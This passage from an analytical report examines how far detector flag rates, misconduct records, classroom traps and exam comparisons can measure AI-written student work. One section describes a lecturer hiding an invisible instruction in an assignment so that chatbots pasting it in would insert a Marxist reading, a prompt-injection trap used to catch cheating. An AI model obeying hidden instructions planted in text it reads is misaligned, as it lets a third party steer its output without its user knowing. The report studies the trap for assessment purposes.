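Turnitin's 2026 release compares results from the "latest version" of its detector with those from the "original version". The company changed the software repeatedly in between. Even the 3.3% figure combines results from different versions, because Turnitin raised the minimum length and changed how it treated opening and closing sentences within weeks of the launch, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

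A new model followed in December 2023. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) explains that from 27 August 2025 the detector also looked for AI text that students had put through a "humaniser", a program that rewords such text to get it past detectors. That November, the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that another change might give drafts and final versions different scores. The release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* list an update on 12 February 2026 that was meant to catch more AI text, so the 14.8% probably also combines results from different versions of the detector.

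In Turnitin's own tests, the detector it launched in 2023 caught 39.7% of documents written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and the detector's replacement caught 76.8%. If the two versions had caught AI-written student papers at these same rates, and the number of such papers had stayed the same, the new software alone would have raised the flag rate from 3.3% to about 6.4%.

The 80% threshold can enlarge the effect. In AI documents that Turnitin had reworded with paraphrasing software, the launch model detected 46% of the sentences and the newer model detected 85%. A fully AI-generated essay with those average results would have scored 46% in early 2023, too low for the 80% count, and 85% a year later. Still, only 10.3% of the first 65 million papers scored 20% or more. Even if the newer model had lifted all of them above 80%, the figure would have been 10.3%. The remaining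 4.5 points would have had to come from papers that the launch model scored below 20% or from growth in AI writing.

That extreme case is unlikely. The launch model mainly recognised text from GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT that most students would have used in 2023. On Turnitin's standard test documents, the launch model did nearly as well as its replacement, catching 89.8% compared with 91.2%. The flag rate also stayed at about 3% through March 2024, more than three months after the model was replaced. The effect of the updates in 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge because Turnitin's announcements don't give comparable test results.

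Keeping the same detector would not have made the comparison fair either, because students in 2026 used newer chatbots, and software from 2023 might have missed much of their output. Some updates may only have kept the detector from falling behind the chatbots. The best check would be to run the 2026 version on a random sample of papers from 2023. Turnitin already does something similar when it tests each update on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT to see how often it wrongly flags human writing.

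The mix of papers scanned may have changed as well as the software. Turnitin checks for AI writing only at institutions that have switched the detector on. In June 2023 nearly 98% of its customers had done so in at least one account, but the company now restricts the detector to customers with a particular paid licence. Some institutions have dropped it. The University of Waterloo in Canada announced in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* that it would switch the detector off in September 2025, a month before the new count began, because it considered such tools unreliable and biased against non-native speakers of English. Universities with a serious AI problem may be more willing to pay for a detector, which would raise the flag rate, while those that have redesigned their assignments around AI may have less use for one.

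The mix of school and university work also affects the overall flag rate. In July 2026, Turnitin published separate rates for the two, covering October 2025 to April 2026 and this time counting papers with more than 80% AI text.

| Country | University papers | Flag rate, universities | School papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 million | 19.4% | 3.5 million |
| Australia | 3.1 million | 10.2% | 0.7 million |
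| United Kingdom | 2.1 million | 9.8% | 0.8 million |

In each of the three countries, between 5% and 6% of school papers were flagged. The rate for university and school papers combined was about 17%. About one in nine of these papers came from schools; if half had, the combined rate would have been about 12%. A shift from school to university work could therefore account for several points of the rise since 2023, but not all of it, because even school papers alone are now flagged at a rate of 5% or 6%, well above 3.3%.

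American universities supplied 86% of the university papers in the table, so a worldwide average from Turnitin mostly reflects the United States. Using the 14.8% for British or Australian universities would overstate their flag rates by about half.

If lecturers allow or require AI more often than they did in 2023, some of the additional papers broke no rule. Those papers are still AI-written, so permission affects what the rise means more than whether it happened.

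Most of the increase from 3.3% to 14.8% is probably real. Neither the new software nor a different mix of papers seems able to explain it alone without strained assumptions, although together they could explain a good deal of it. The exact ratio of four and a half is not very reliable.

### More than half of Australian assignments

Turnitin's data also led to reports in July 2026 that more than half of Australian university assignments used AI. InDaily put the figure at 53.6% of submissions from October 2025 to April 2026. The sample was the 3.1 million Australian university papers in the table above, so the chance error is about 0.03 percentage points.

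The threshold is much less certain. *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem* (Borek, 2026) describes the 53.6% as submissions with "at least some AI", which it says includes grammar checking and citation support. Borek is Turnitin's senior director for the Asia-Pacific region, but this description is hard to reconcile with the company's user guide. According to the guide, the detector doesn't target ordinary spelling and grammar corrections and usually doesn't flag them. The software also removes references before it calculates a score. The detector probably would flag a paragraph that Grammarly, a writing assistant, had paraphrased with its generative features.

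"At least some" could mean any score above zero or a score of at least 20%. If it means any score above zero, the 53.6% includes the low scores that Turnitin considers too unreliable to show to lecturers, and many of those papers may contain no AI text. If it means at least 20%, the figure can be compared with the 10.3% from 2023 and is about five times as high.

Either way, the 53.6% is a poor guide to largely AI-written work. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that about half of US university work also contained at least some AI writing. Yet the share of papers with more than 80% AI text was nearly twice as high in the United States as in Australia. The 10.2% is more informative for Australia, but it leaves out papers in which a language model wrote between half and 80% of the text. Turnitin's Australian figures don't show how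 many of the other 43% fall in that range.

Borek concludes from the same data that most students use AI in limited ways and that a small minority account for the heaviest use. The first conclusion is plausible, but to reach the second, Borek treats a share of papers as a share of students.

### Who chooses what to scan

Quetext, a company that sells plagiarism and AI checks, has published a far higher flag rate. In its 2026 report, 84.64% of about 500,000 documents scored at least 80%, down from 97.04% the year before. The share was 86.17% for student accounts. In a survey for the same report, only one in four students said they had ever submitted AI-generated text as their own.

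These results can both be right, because people choose what to check with Quetext. A student who has generated an essay has a strong reason to check whether a detector will flag it, while one who wrote every word may never think to. Suppose 12 of 100 students have a largely AI-written essay, as in the invented class. If 11 of these 12 scan their essays and only two of the other 88 do, a perfect detector will flag 11 of 13 scans. That is 84.6%, the same as Quetext's rate, even though only 12% of the class's essays are largely AI-written.

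Repeated scans have the same effect. Someone who repeatedly rewords and rescans a generated essay could add five flagged documents to the total before handing in one. Teachers can also distort the count if they mainly scan essays they already suspect. Quetext's teacher accounts had a flag rate of 79.39%.

Selection may not be the whole explanation, as the software may also be flagging many human texts. In May 2026 Quetext flagged 99.23% of documents, which would leave almost no human writing among that month's scans. Another reason for caution is that the report lists 450,000 of the 500,000 documents as scoring at least 80%, which would be 90% rather than 84.64%.

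Quetext's 80% also differs from Turnitin's because it rates how likely the text is to be AI-generated, whereas Turnitin's is the share of sentences flagged as AI-generated. An essay with a generated introduction and conclusion might get a high likelihood from Quetext and a score of 30% from Turnitin. Nearly half of Quetext's documents had only 150 to 600 words. The total also includes work by copywriters, businesses and agencies, so the 84.64% isn't an estimate of the share of students or student papers.

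Turnitin has less of a selection problem because it automatically scans work submitted through any assignment with the detector on, so students don't choose which essays to include. Universities and lecturers still influence the sample by deciding whether to pay for the detector and which assignments to run through Turnitin. The sample also excludes work that isn't long-form prose, such as code, calculations and very short answers. What remains is mostly the kind of writing that a chatbot can easily produce, so the flag rate may be higher than the share of all coursework that is AI-written. Turnitin's published counts also don't make clear whether a draft and a later final version count as one paper or two.

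Detector counts can leave out much of the work students submit. Turnitin scanned 2.1 million papers from UK universities for AI text in seven months, which is most of an academic year. The country has 2.94 million students, so that is fewer than one paper per student. The 9.8% therefore covers a small part of British coursework, from the universities that chose to use the detector.

### What the sellers gain

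Turnitin and Quetext both sell detectors, and a high flag rate gives universities a reason to buy one. Turnitin announced the 14.8% figure in a release that also promoted Clarity, a product that records how students write an essay and gives them an AI assistant that won't write it for them. In May 2026, Turnitin used the figure again to advertise a Google Classroom add-on, saying the figure showed an "urgent need" for tools that support responsible AI use. The company also helped pay for the Tyton survey it quoted beside its 2024 count.

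Turnitin's *Data shows a nearly 50% drop in near-total outsourcing of student writing* (2026) reports a separate flag rate for Clarity, where students outsourced nearly all of a text to AI about half as often. Students may well outsource less when a lecturer can see how they wrote an essay, but lecturers who adopt such a product may also set different assignments or explain their rules more carefully, so their students might have submitted less AI text anyway. Assigning classes to Clarity at random would separate these effects.

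Turnitin also has reasons to keep its customers calm. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts. Newcastle was worried about the use of student data for AI. Westminster said that the plagiarism checker was "largely ineffective" against generated work, and that the AI detectors were inconclusive and could flag innocent students. A month later, Borek argued that there was no need to panic and universities should adopt "AI with guardrails", which is also how Turnitin describes Clarity's assistant. The company can therefore recommend the same product whether it presents its data as alarming or reassuring.

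Turnitin's commercial interest is more likely to affect which thresholds and comparisons it publicises than to make it invent figures. For example, it may compare a new detector with an old one without testing both on the same papers. In 2024, when it could have gained from reporting a surge, it reported a flat rate, and Chechitelli told Prothero that heavy AI use was "not pervasive".

Outsiders can't check the totals without the papers, but universities can check their own share. Since February 2024, Turnitin has let administrators see combined AI scores for their institution. A university could publish its flag rate along with the number of students, the types of assignment and its rules on AI. These details would make the figure much easier to interpret than a national average.

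## Correcting detector counts for errors

Even if Turnitin scanned every student paper in a country, its flag rate would not equal the prevalence of AI-written work, because detectors flag some papers that students wrote themselves and miss some that a language model wrote. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written papers that a detector wrongly flags, and *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written papers that it correctly flags. Anyone who knows both rates can calculate the prevalence from the flag rate.

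Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are AI-written and the detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 85 of the 100 AI-written papers and 9 of the other 900. That makes 94 papers, a flag rate of 9.4%. In general:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving this for the prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

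In the example, (9.4 − 1) ÷ (85 − 1) = 10%, which is the true share.

### Which error matters more

The table applies the correction to the 3.3% flag rate that Kuykendall reported in 2023 and the 14.8% rate that Turnitin published in 2026. A sensitivity of 85% is plausible for unedited text, since Turnitin's December 2023 model caught 77% to 91% of generated documents in the company's own tests.

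| Flag rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Corrected prevalence | Share of flagged papers that students wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 85% | 1% | 2.7% | 29% |
| 3.3% | 85% | 3% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 3.3% | 50% | 1% | 4.7% | 29% |
| 14.8% | 85% | 1% | 16.4% | 6% |
| 14.8% | 85% | 3% | 14.4% | 17% |
| 14.8% | 50% | 1% | 28.2% | 5% |

With a flag rate of 3.3%, the corrected estimate depends mostly on the false positive rate. Raising that rate from 1% to 3% removes almost the whole estimate, because nearly all the papers are human-written and could be wrongly flagged. With a flag rate of 14.8%, the same change lowers the estimate by only two points. Missed AI text matters much more at this flag rate, and a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 50% adds 12 points.

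At a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%, the two errors cancel out when about 6% of papers are AI-written. The flag rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Turnitin's 2023 figure may therefore have overstated the prevalence and its 2026 figure understated it, in which case AI-written work grew by more than the flag rate did. If the false positive rate was 1% in both years, the prevalence rose sixfold, but if it was 3% in 2023 and 1% in 2026, the prevalence rose 45-fold.

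The flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be. Turnitin flagged 3.3% of all papers in 2023, so it can't have wrongly flagged 4% of human-written papers unless it flagged human writing more often than AI text.

The last column matters to a lecturer with one flagged essay. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) object that AI detection, unlike plagiarism detection, relies on estimates that nobody can verify. A lecturer can compare a copied passage with its source but has no source to check a flagged essay against. Average error rates are easier to check, because researchers can test a detector on papers whose origin they know.

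### Turnitin's error rates

In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli defines a false positive as fully human-written text that Turnitin's software identifies as AI-generated, and puts the rate below 1%. Chechitelli specifies in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* that this rate applies to documents with a score of at least 20%. Turnitin confirmed the figure on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023).

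Fewer human-written papers will reach a score of 80% than 20%, so the false positive rate for the 3.3% and 14.8% figures should be even lower. If it was 0.1%, the corrected prevalence for 2023 is 3.8% instead of 2.7%.

But Turnitin's definition of a false positive doesn't quite fit a count of largely AI-written work. Suppose a language model wrote 30% of an essay and the detector gives it 85%. Turnitin wouldn't call that a false positive, because the essay isn't fully human-written, yet the essay is wrongly included in the 80% count. The count also leaves out largely AI-written essays that correctly score less than 80%. The correction therefore needs a lower sensitivity than the one for wholly generated essays, by an amount that depends on how many students mix their own writing with a chatbot's.

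### Independent tests

Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test by Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some human-written, some AI-generated and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the human-written essays. This suggests a low false positive rate, but the sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. Even if all 81 essays had been human-written, a detector with a 3% rate would have had about an 8% chance of flagging none.

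Turnitin was worse at estimating how much of an essay was AI text. Its scores were often too high for essays with 15% to 40% AI text and consistently too low for those with 70% to 100%. This pattern would make the 14.8% figure too low, because some AI-generated essays would fall short of the 80% threshold. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that the company accepts missing some AI text to avoid unfounded accusations, and that scores might follow a different pattern on real student papers than on a small set of artificial mixtures.

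Rewording lowers sensitivity for other detectors too. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested several on text from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The best three scored between 94% and 99.7% on the original text, but 81% to 84% after a paraphrasing tool reworded it.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a far larger drop on research abstracts. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI-generated versions after programs designed to disguise AI text had reworked them. If every student used such a program, correcting the flag rate could not produce a usable estimate. With a sensitivity of 4% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula divides by only three percentage points, so an error of 0.1 points in the flag rate would move the estimated prevalence by more than three points. Use of these programs is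 probably less common than that. If one in five AI-written papers had gone through one, the average sensitivity would fall from 85% to about 69%, and the estimate for 2026 would rise from 16% to 20%.

The same research suggests that detectors can overcount heavily by flagging human writing that AI has only lightly edited. When a language model had lightly edited human-written abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38% of those from 2013–15 and 49% of those from 2023–25. Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. A student who has an essay edited this way may have broken a rule, but most of the wording and all of the argument can still be the student's own. In the invented class, 24 of the 100 students used AI only to correct or polish their prose. If each handed in one such essay and the detector flagged 49% of them, that would add about 12 flagged essays, the same as the number of students with largely AI-written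 work.

That result may not carry over to Turnitin, whose user guide says it usually doesn't flag ordinary grammar corrections. Abstracts are also much shorter than most essays. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a corrected flag rate must be too low just because detectors miss some AI text.

General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for a detector, and counting the essays they flag reveals very little about how many students in a class submitted AI-written work. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) tested three chatbots on 25 human-written computing texts from before 2020. Claude 4 Sonnet misclassified 7 of the texts as AI-generated, Gemini 2.5 Pro misclassified 8, and GPT-4 Turbo misclassified 22.

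### Writers whom detectors misjudge

A detector's false positive rate can also differ between groups of students. In the best-known study, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English exam. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders (Liang, 2026, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*).

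Liang attributes these false positives to the detectors' reliance on how predictable the wording was. Language models tend to choose likely words, and so do people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Those seven detectors are now out of date, and newer results are mixed. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the manuscripts, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and six flagged at least 88%. Professional human editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison,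 so it doesn't measure bias against non-native speakers, but it does show that one detector's false positive rate can't be applied to another. A low false positive rate is also not enough reason to recommend a detector, because a detector that flags nothing has a rate of zero.

Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays from before ChatGPT and found no higher false positive rate for international applicants. False positives therefore can't explain much of the gap in their 2025 data, where GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The evidence on other groups is thinner. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises the concern that autistic writers face a higher false positive rate, but its experiment used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for a much older language model.

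If a detector's false positive rate does differ between groups, the correction has to use an average that reflects the mix of students being studied. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human-written papers by native speakers and 5% of those by non-native speakers. The overall false positive rate is 1.4% at a university where a tenth of the papers come from non-native speakers, and 3% at one where half do. If both universities had a flag rate of 3.3% and the detector's sensitivity was 85%, the estimated prevalence would be 2.3% at the first and 0.4% at the second.

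### Running the detector on old papers

Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on papers that students wrote for the same purpose before November 2022, instead of borrowing a rate from other kinds of text. Almost anything the detector flags in those older papers is a mistake. Isley and colleagues ran detectors on three years of applications from before ChatGPT and three from after. The table shows the share of essays each detector flagged, first counting only those it classed as AI-written, then adding those it classed as a mixture of human and AI text.

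| Year | GPTZero, AI-written (high confidence) | GPTZero, AI-written or mixed (any confidence) | Pangram, AI-written | Pangram, AI-written or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 24.0% | 7.4% | 27.5% |
| 2024 | 21.9% | 45.4% | 17.8% | 40.7% |
| 2025 | 29.4% | 53.7% | 23.2% | 34.5% |

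The false positive rate is so low that correcting for it hardly changes GPTZero's strict count. If the detector missed nothing, 29.3% of the 2025 essays were AI-written, and if its sensitivity was 85%, 34% were. Old papers can't be used to measure sensitivity, so the design gives only a minimum. Even that minimum depends on what the detector counts as AI-written, and GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. False positives can't explain the gap between GPTZero's 29.4% and Pangram's 23.2% for the same essays, so either one detector catches more AI text or the two use different standards for what counts as AI-written.

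The baseline also helps researchers choose a threshold. Isley and colleagues rejected the looser categories for their main estimate because these wrongly flagged too many applicants. Errors accumulate when each person submits several texts. GPTZero's strict count flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the old essays, but 0.5% to 1.4% of the old applicants had at least one flagged essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of papers at random, about a third of students who write 40 papers over a degree without AI will have at least one flagged. A university that counted every student with a flagged paper would badly overstate the number who had used AI.

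The old and new papers must go through the same process. When Isley and colleagues used a language model to strip headers and essay questions from the files, 2.7% of the essays changed category, most from AI-written to something else. The cut-off date also matters. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the slightly higher rate that year could reflect a few early users, or chance.

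Universities keep archives of coursework, so they could easily copy this design. Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues did so on a small scale in April 2023 for *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023), using work that computer science and engineering students had submitted between 2016 and 2018. GPTZero wrongly flagged 52 of the 114 submissions. GPTZero's 2026 software flagged almost none of the old admissions essays, so such tests go out of date quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found two early detectors unreliable on both human-written and AI-written text. A university using the correction today would have to test its current detector, but 1,000 old papers would be enough to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points either way.

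*Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* (Ison, 2025) applied a detector-style measurement to 40 doctoral dissertations. The average share of AI text was 2.3% in 2020 and 20.4% in 2025. The 2020 figure is probably almost all error, and subtracting it leaves a rise of about 18 points. But the sample averages fewer than seven dissertations a year, so one or two unusual authors could shift a year's figure considerably.

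### Estimating the AI share of a whole body of text

A researcher can estimate how much AI text a thousand essays contain without deciding which essays contain it. Suppose the word "crucial" appeared in 1% of the sentences in student essays before ChatGPT and appears in 6% of the sentences in generated essays. If it now appears in 2% of the sentences that students submit, the share of AI-generated sentences is (2 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 20%. This is the same correction as before, with the word used as a very weak detector that has a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 6%.

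Liang and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), using many words at once. They treat the whole body of text as a mixture:

distribution of the text = (1 − α)P + αQ

P describes how people write such texts, Q describes how a language model writes them, and α is the AI share. To estimate α, researchers first collect texts from before ChatGPT and have a language model generate comparable ones. They count the share of sentences in each set that contain each word. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) writes out the next step. For every sentence in the new texts, the researchers calculate how probable its combination of present and absent words would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a language model had, Q(x). The estimate is the value of α that makes all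 the sentences together most probable, which means the value that maximises this sum:

sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

One sentence may be only slightly more probable under Q than under P, which is far too little evidence to accuse anyone. Over thousands of sentences, these slight differences give a fairly precise estimate of the share of AI-written text. Liang and colleagues removed technical terms and used only adjectives, which gave more stable results than other kinds of words.

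The method's estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points when tested on mixtures of human and AI-generated peer reviews with a known AI share. An error of that size is tolerable if the true share is 20%, but at 3% it could be nearly as large as the share itself. Three ordinary detectors gave almost the same estimate for the mixtures whatever the true share was. On real reviews for machine-learning conferences, the method's estimates were close to zero before ChatGPT and rose sharply afterwards. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise, which suggests that the method doesn't mistake recent writing in general for AI text.

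Liang and colleagues have since used the method on scientific papers, consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. Other researchers mostly apply it to scientific papers, as in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026). *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) adds a simpler check, which projects word frequencies forward from 2021 and 2022 and treats any excess as a minimum for AI use. If a word is projected to appear in 2% of papers but appears in 7%, AI was probably used in at least 5% of them.

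Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this kind for ordinary university coursework. Mak and Walasek come close with their counts of eight ChatGPT words in student reports, but they don't estimate an AI share. The nearest application is to college admissions essays. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a selective American university, using old essays as examples of human writing and GPT-4o essays as examples of AI writing. The estimated AI share was 3% to 5% before ChatGPT became widely available to applicants. In the 2023–24 cycle it averaged 8.0% for applicants who paid the application fee and 10.2% for those with a fee waiver, who tend to be poorer.

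The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so roughly four or five points of the later figures are probably error as well. This may be because Lee and colleagues adapted the method to score each essay separately. An individual score can't fall below zero, so random errors on human-written essays can only raise the average. The researchers treat the scores as a guide to overall trends, not as proof about any applicant.

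A university could apply the original method to coursework by taking old essays from its archive and having current chatbots answer the same questions. These reference texts would need to closely match the subject and the students being assessed. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines this problem in scientific papers by comparing a single reference for all authors with separate references for each country and field. It also runs the estimator on papers from 2021, when the result should be zero. A university would need to run the same test on coursework, and to update the chatbot-written texts regularly as chatbots' vocabulary changes.

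The result would still be a share of sentences. If α is 10% and all essays are equally long, a tenth of the essays could be entirely generated, or every essay could contain a few generated sentences. The share of largely AI-written essays could be anything from zero to just under 20%. It would be just under 20% if a language model wrote slightly more than half of each affected essay and none of the other essays.

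## Misconduct records, classroom traps and exam comparisons

Universities have records of students they have punished, even if they have never surveyed students or tested a detector. For *Revealed* (2025), The Guardian sent freedom-of-information requests to 155 UK universities, and 131 supplied at least some figures. They recorded almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Figures up to May 2025 suggested a rate of about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024–25. That rate is less than a tenth of the 8% of UK undergraduates who told HEPI in December 2024 that they had put AI text directly into assessed work.

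The records count cases, so a student caught twice appears twice, and a case can involve any forbidden use of AI. More than 27% of the universities that responded did not yet record AI misuse separately in 2023–24. Dividing the 7,000 cases by the rate of 5.1 per 1,000 students gives about 1.4 million students, less than half of the UK total, so the rate probably excludes universities that did not record AI cases separately.

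Better record-keeping may also explain part of the threefold rise. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 cases per 1,000 students, slightly more than AI cases rose. Some students may have switched from copying to using AI, but universities may also have started recording as AI misconduct cases they would previously have recorded as plagiarism. ChatGPT was also unavailable for about the first two months of 2022–23.

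Universities also differ in how they handle suspicions. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* reports on similar requests to the 24 research universities of the Russell Group. Queen Mary University of London imposed penalties in all 89 of its suspected AI cases in 2023–24. The University of Glasgow had done so in 78 of 130, with some investigations still open. Other universities reported only a handful of cases. A university may report few cases because few of its students cheat, its markers rarely suspect them, or it requires strong proof.

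### What markers miss

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) measured how often markers who did not know about the test noticed AI-written work. In the summer of 2023, the researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 papers written by GPT-4 for online exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Real students submitted 1,134 papers for the same exams. The researchers gave GPT-4 the exam questions in a standard prompt and submitted its answers almost unchanged.

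Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written papers, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of them. All four were short-answer papers, and none of the 17 generated essays was flagged. On average, the AI papers scored about half a grade boundary higher than real students' papers.

With only 63 papers, the 95% interval for the share noticed runs from roughly 2% to 15%. Scarfe and colleagues think markers would notice even fewer real cases, because students who cheat can disguise the text by editing it. The exam software had no AI detector, though, and many universities have used one since. A marker's suspicion also doesn't prove that a student cheated, and Scarfe told The Guardian that AI use is "near impossible to prove", whatever percentage a detector gives.

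Scaling up the proven cases to account for the papers that markers miss gives very different estimates depending on how many AI-written papers each student submits. If markers notice 6.35% of these papers and each student involved submits only one, 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students would mean that about 8% of students had submitted AI-written work. If each submits ten, and markers have the same independent chance of noticing each paper, they would catch about 48% of these students at least once, and the estimate would fall to 1.1%. Both calculations assume that every suspicion leads to a proven case, so the true figures would be higher if many don't.

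Apart from any wrongful verdicts, the records therefore give a minimum for AI misconduct. The number of largely AI-written submissions could be lower than the number of proven cases, because some of those cases may concern only a single paragraph or a forbidden translation tool.

Scarfe and colleagues say they can't estimate how many of the real students used AI in the exams. The marks are weak evidence that most students didn't paste in unedited answers from GPT-4, because only 16% of real submissions scored higher than the median AI paper in the same module. But the researchers point out that students may have used AI and then made its answers worse by editing them.

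### A hidden instruction

Lecturers can also set a trap by adding an instruction to an assignment in invisible text. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot copies the hidden instruction too, and the chatbot may follow it. *I Set A Trap To Catch My Students Cheating With AI* describes how Teague tried this on first-year history students at a small American university. They had to write about a book on a thwarted 1800 rebellion of enslaved people in Virginia. The hidden text asked for a paper "from a Marxist perspective", which had little to do with the book.

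The trap identified AI use in 33 of the 122 papers Teague received. He told the students this and gave them a chance to admit using AI before he failed them. Another 14 students admitted it, which brought the total to 47 papers, or 39%.

The 14 confessions show that the trap misses many papers written with AI. It caught 33 of the 47 papers, so its detection rate is at most 70%, and lower if other students used AI without admitting it. A student can avoid the trap by typing the question in their own words or by deleting the out-of-place reference to Marxism.

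False positives are less of a problem, although a student could choose a Marxist reading without any help, and screen-reading software might read the hidden line aloud to blind students. At least eight students came to Teague's office to dispute the accusation, but none could explain what Marxism is. Teague said ChatGPT had given students the choice of including the Marxist reading, and one told him they had agreed because they thought it sounded smart.

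The 39% is harder to use as an estimate of largely AI-written work. The trap shows that a chatbot processed the assignment and influenced the paper, but not how much of the text it wrote. A student who asked for an outline and then wrote every sentence could also have included the Marxism. Teague describes the papers as "at least partially" written by AI, and a few students seem to have mixed their own ideas with generated text. Some of the 14 who confessed may have used AI only lightly and admitted it because they were afraid of failing.

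Instead of punishing the students, Teague had them read and reflect on an essay about AI. This assignment also had a hidden instruction, which caught only one of the 36 students who completed it. Most of the others may have written their own responses, but they also knew by then that Teague set traps.

### The Brown exams

A lecturer can also compare the same students' work with and without supervision. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) describes an unplanned comparison of this kind by Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, in the spring of 2026. After a gunman killed two students on campus the previous December, Serrano let his welfare economics class take a closed-book midterm at home. Forty of the 86 students scored 100. When his graders put the questions to ChatGPT, it answered one with a convoluted argument instead of a much simpler proof. Dozens of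 students had given the same argument. Serrano then made the final exam in-person.

| | Spring 2026 | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled | 86 | Up to 30 |
| Midterm average | 96, at home | 65 to 80, in person |
| Final exam average | 48.6, in person | Never below 65 |

According to Inside Higher Ed's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*, 18 students dropped the course after Serrano's announcement and nine more skipped the final. Of these 27, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Of the 59 who sat the final, 19 failed. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that only two students scored within 10% of their midterm mark. Serrano estimates that at least 50 students (the count is from The Next Web), or 58% of the class, cheated on the midterm. In Svrluga (2026), *An Ivy League professor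 suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*, he calls it "basically impossible" to find another explanation for the data.

Some of the drop from 96 to 48 would have happened without any cheating, because students had unlimited time at home and took a different exam in the classroom. Serrano's earlier finals are a fairer comparison, and the 2026 average was at least 16 points below those. The students may have differed too. Enrolment roughly tripled in a term when the syllabus promised take-home exams, which may have attracted weaker students as well as some who planned to cheat. Those who had counted on a take-home final may have studied less, and some were still anxious about sitting in a classroom after the shooting. Three students scored 100 on the midterm and zero on the final, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. They may have given up rather than learned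 nothing, and without them the average would have been about 51.

None of this explains why dozens of students gave ChatGPT's strange proof, so many of them probably did cheat with AI. But they could have cheated in other ways too, such as by opening the textbook. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) reports that students who often studied together handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions. They may have copied from each other, or one of them may have shared a chatbot's answers.

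The midterm average alone isn't enough to work out how many students cheated, because it also depends on how well the honest students did. Suppose every cheater scored 100 and the class averaged 96. If the honest students averaged 80, then 80% of the class cheated. If they averaged 90 because they had unlimited time, the figure is 60%. Serrano had never given the course a take-home midterm before, so he has no earlier average from which to estimate the honest students' scores.

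### From one class to many

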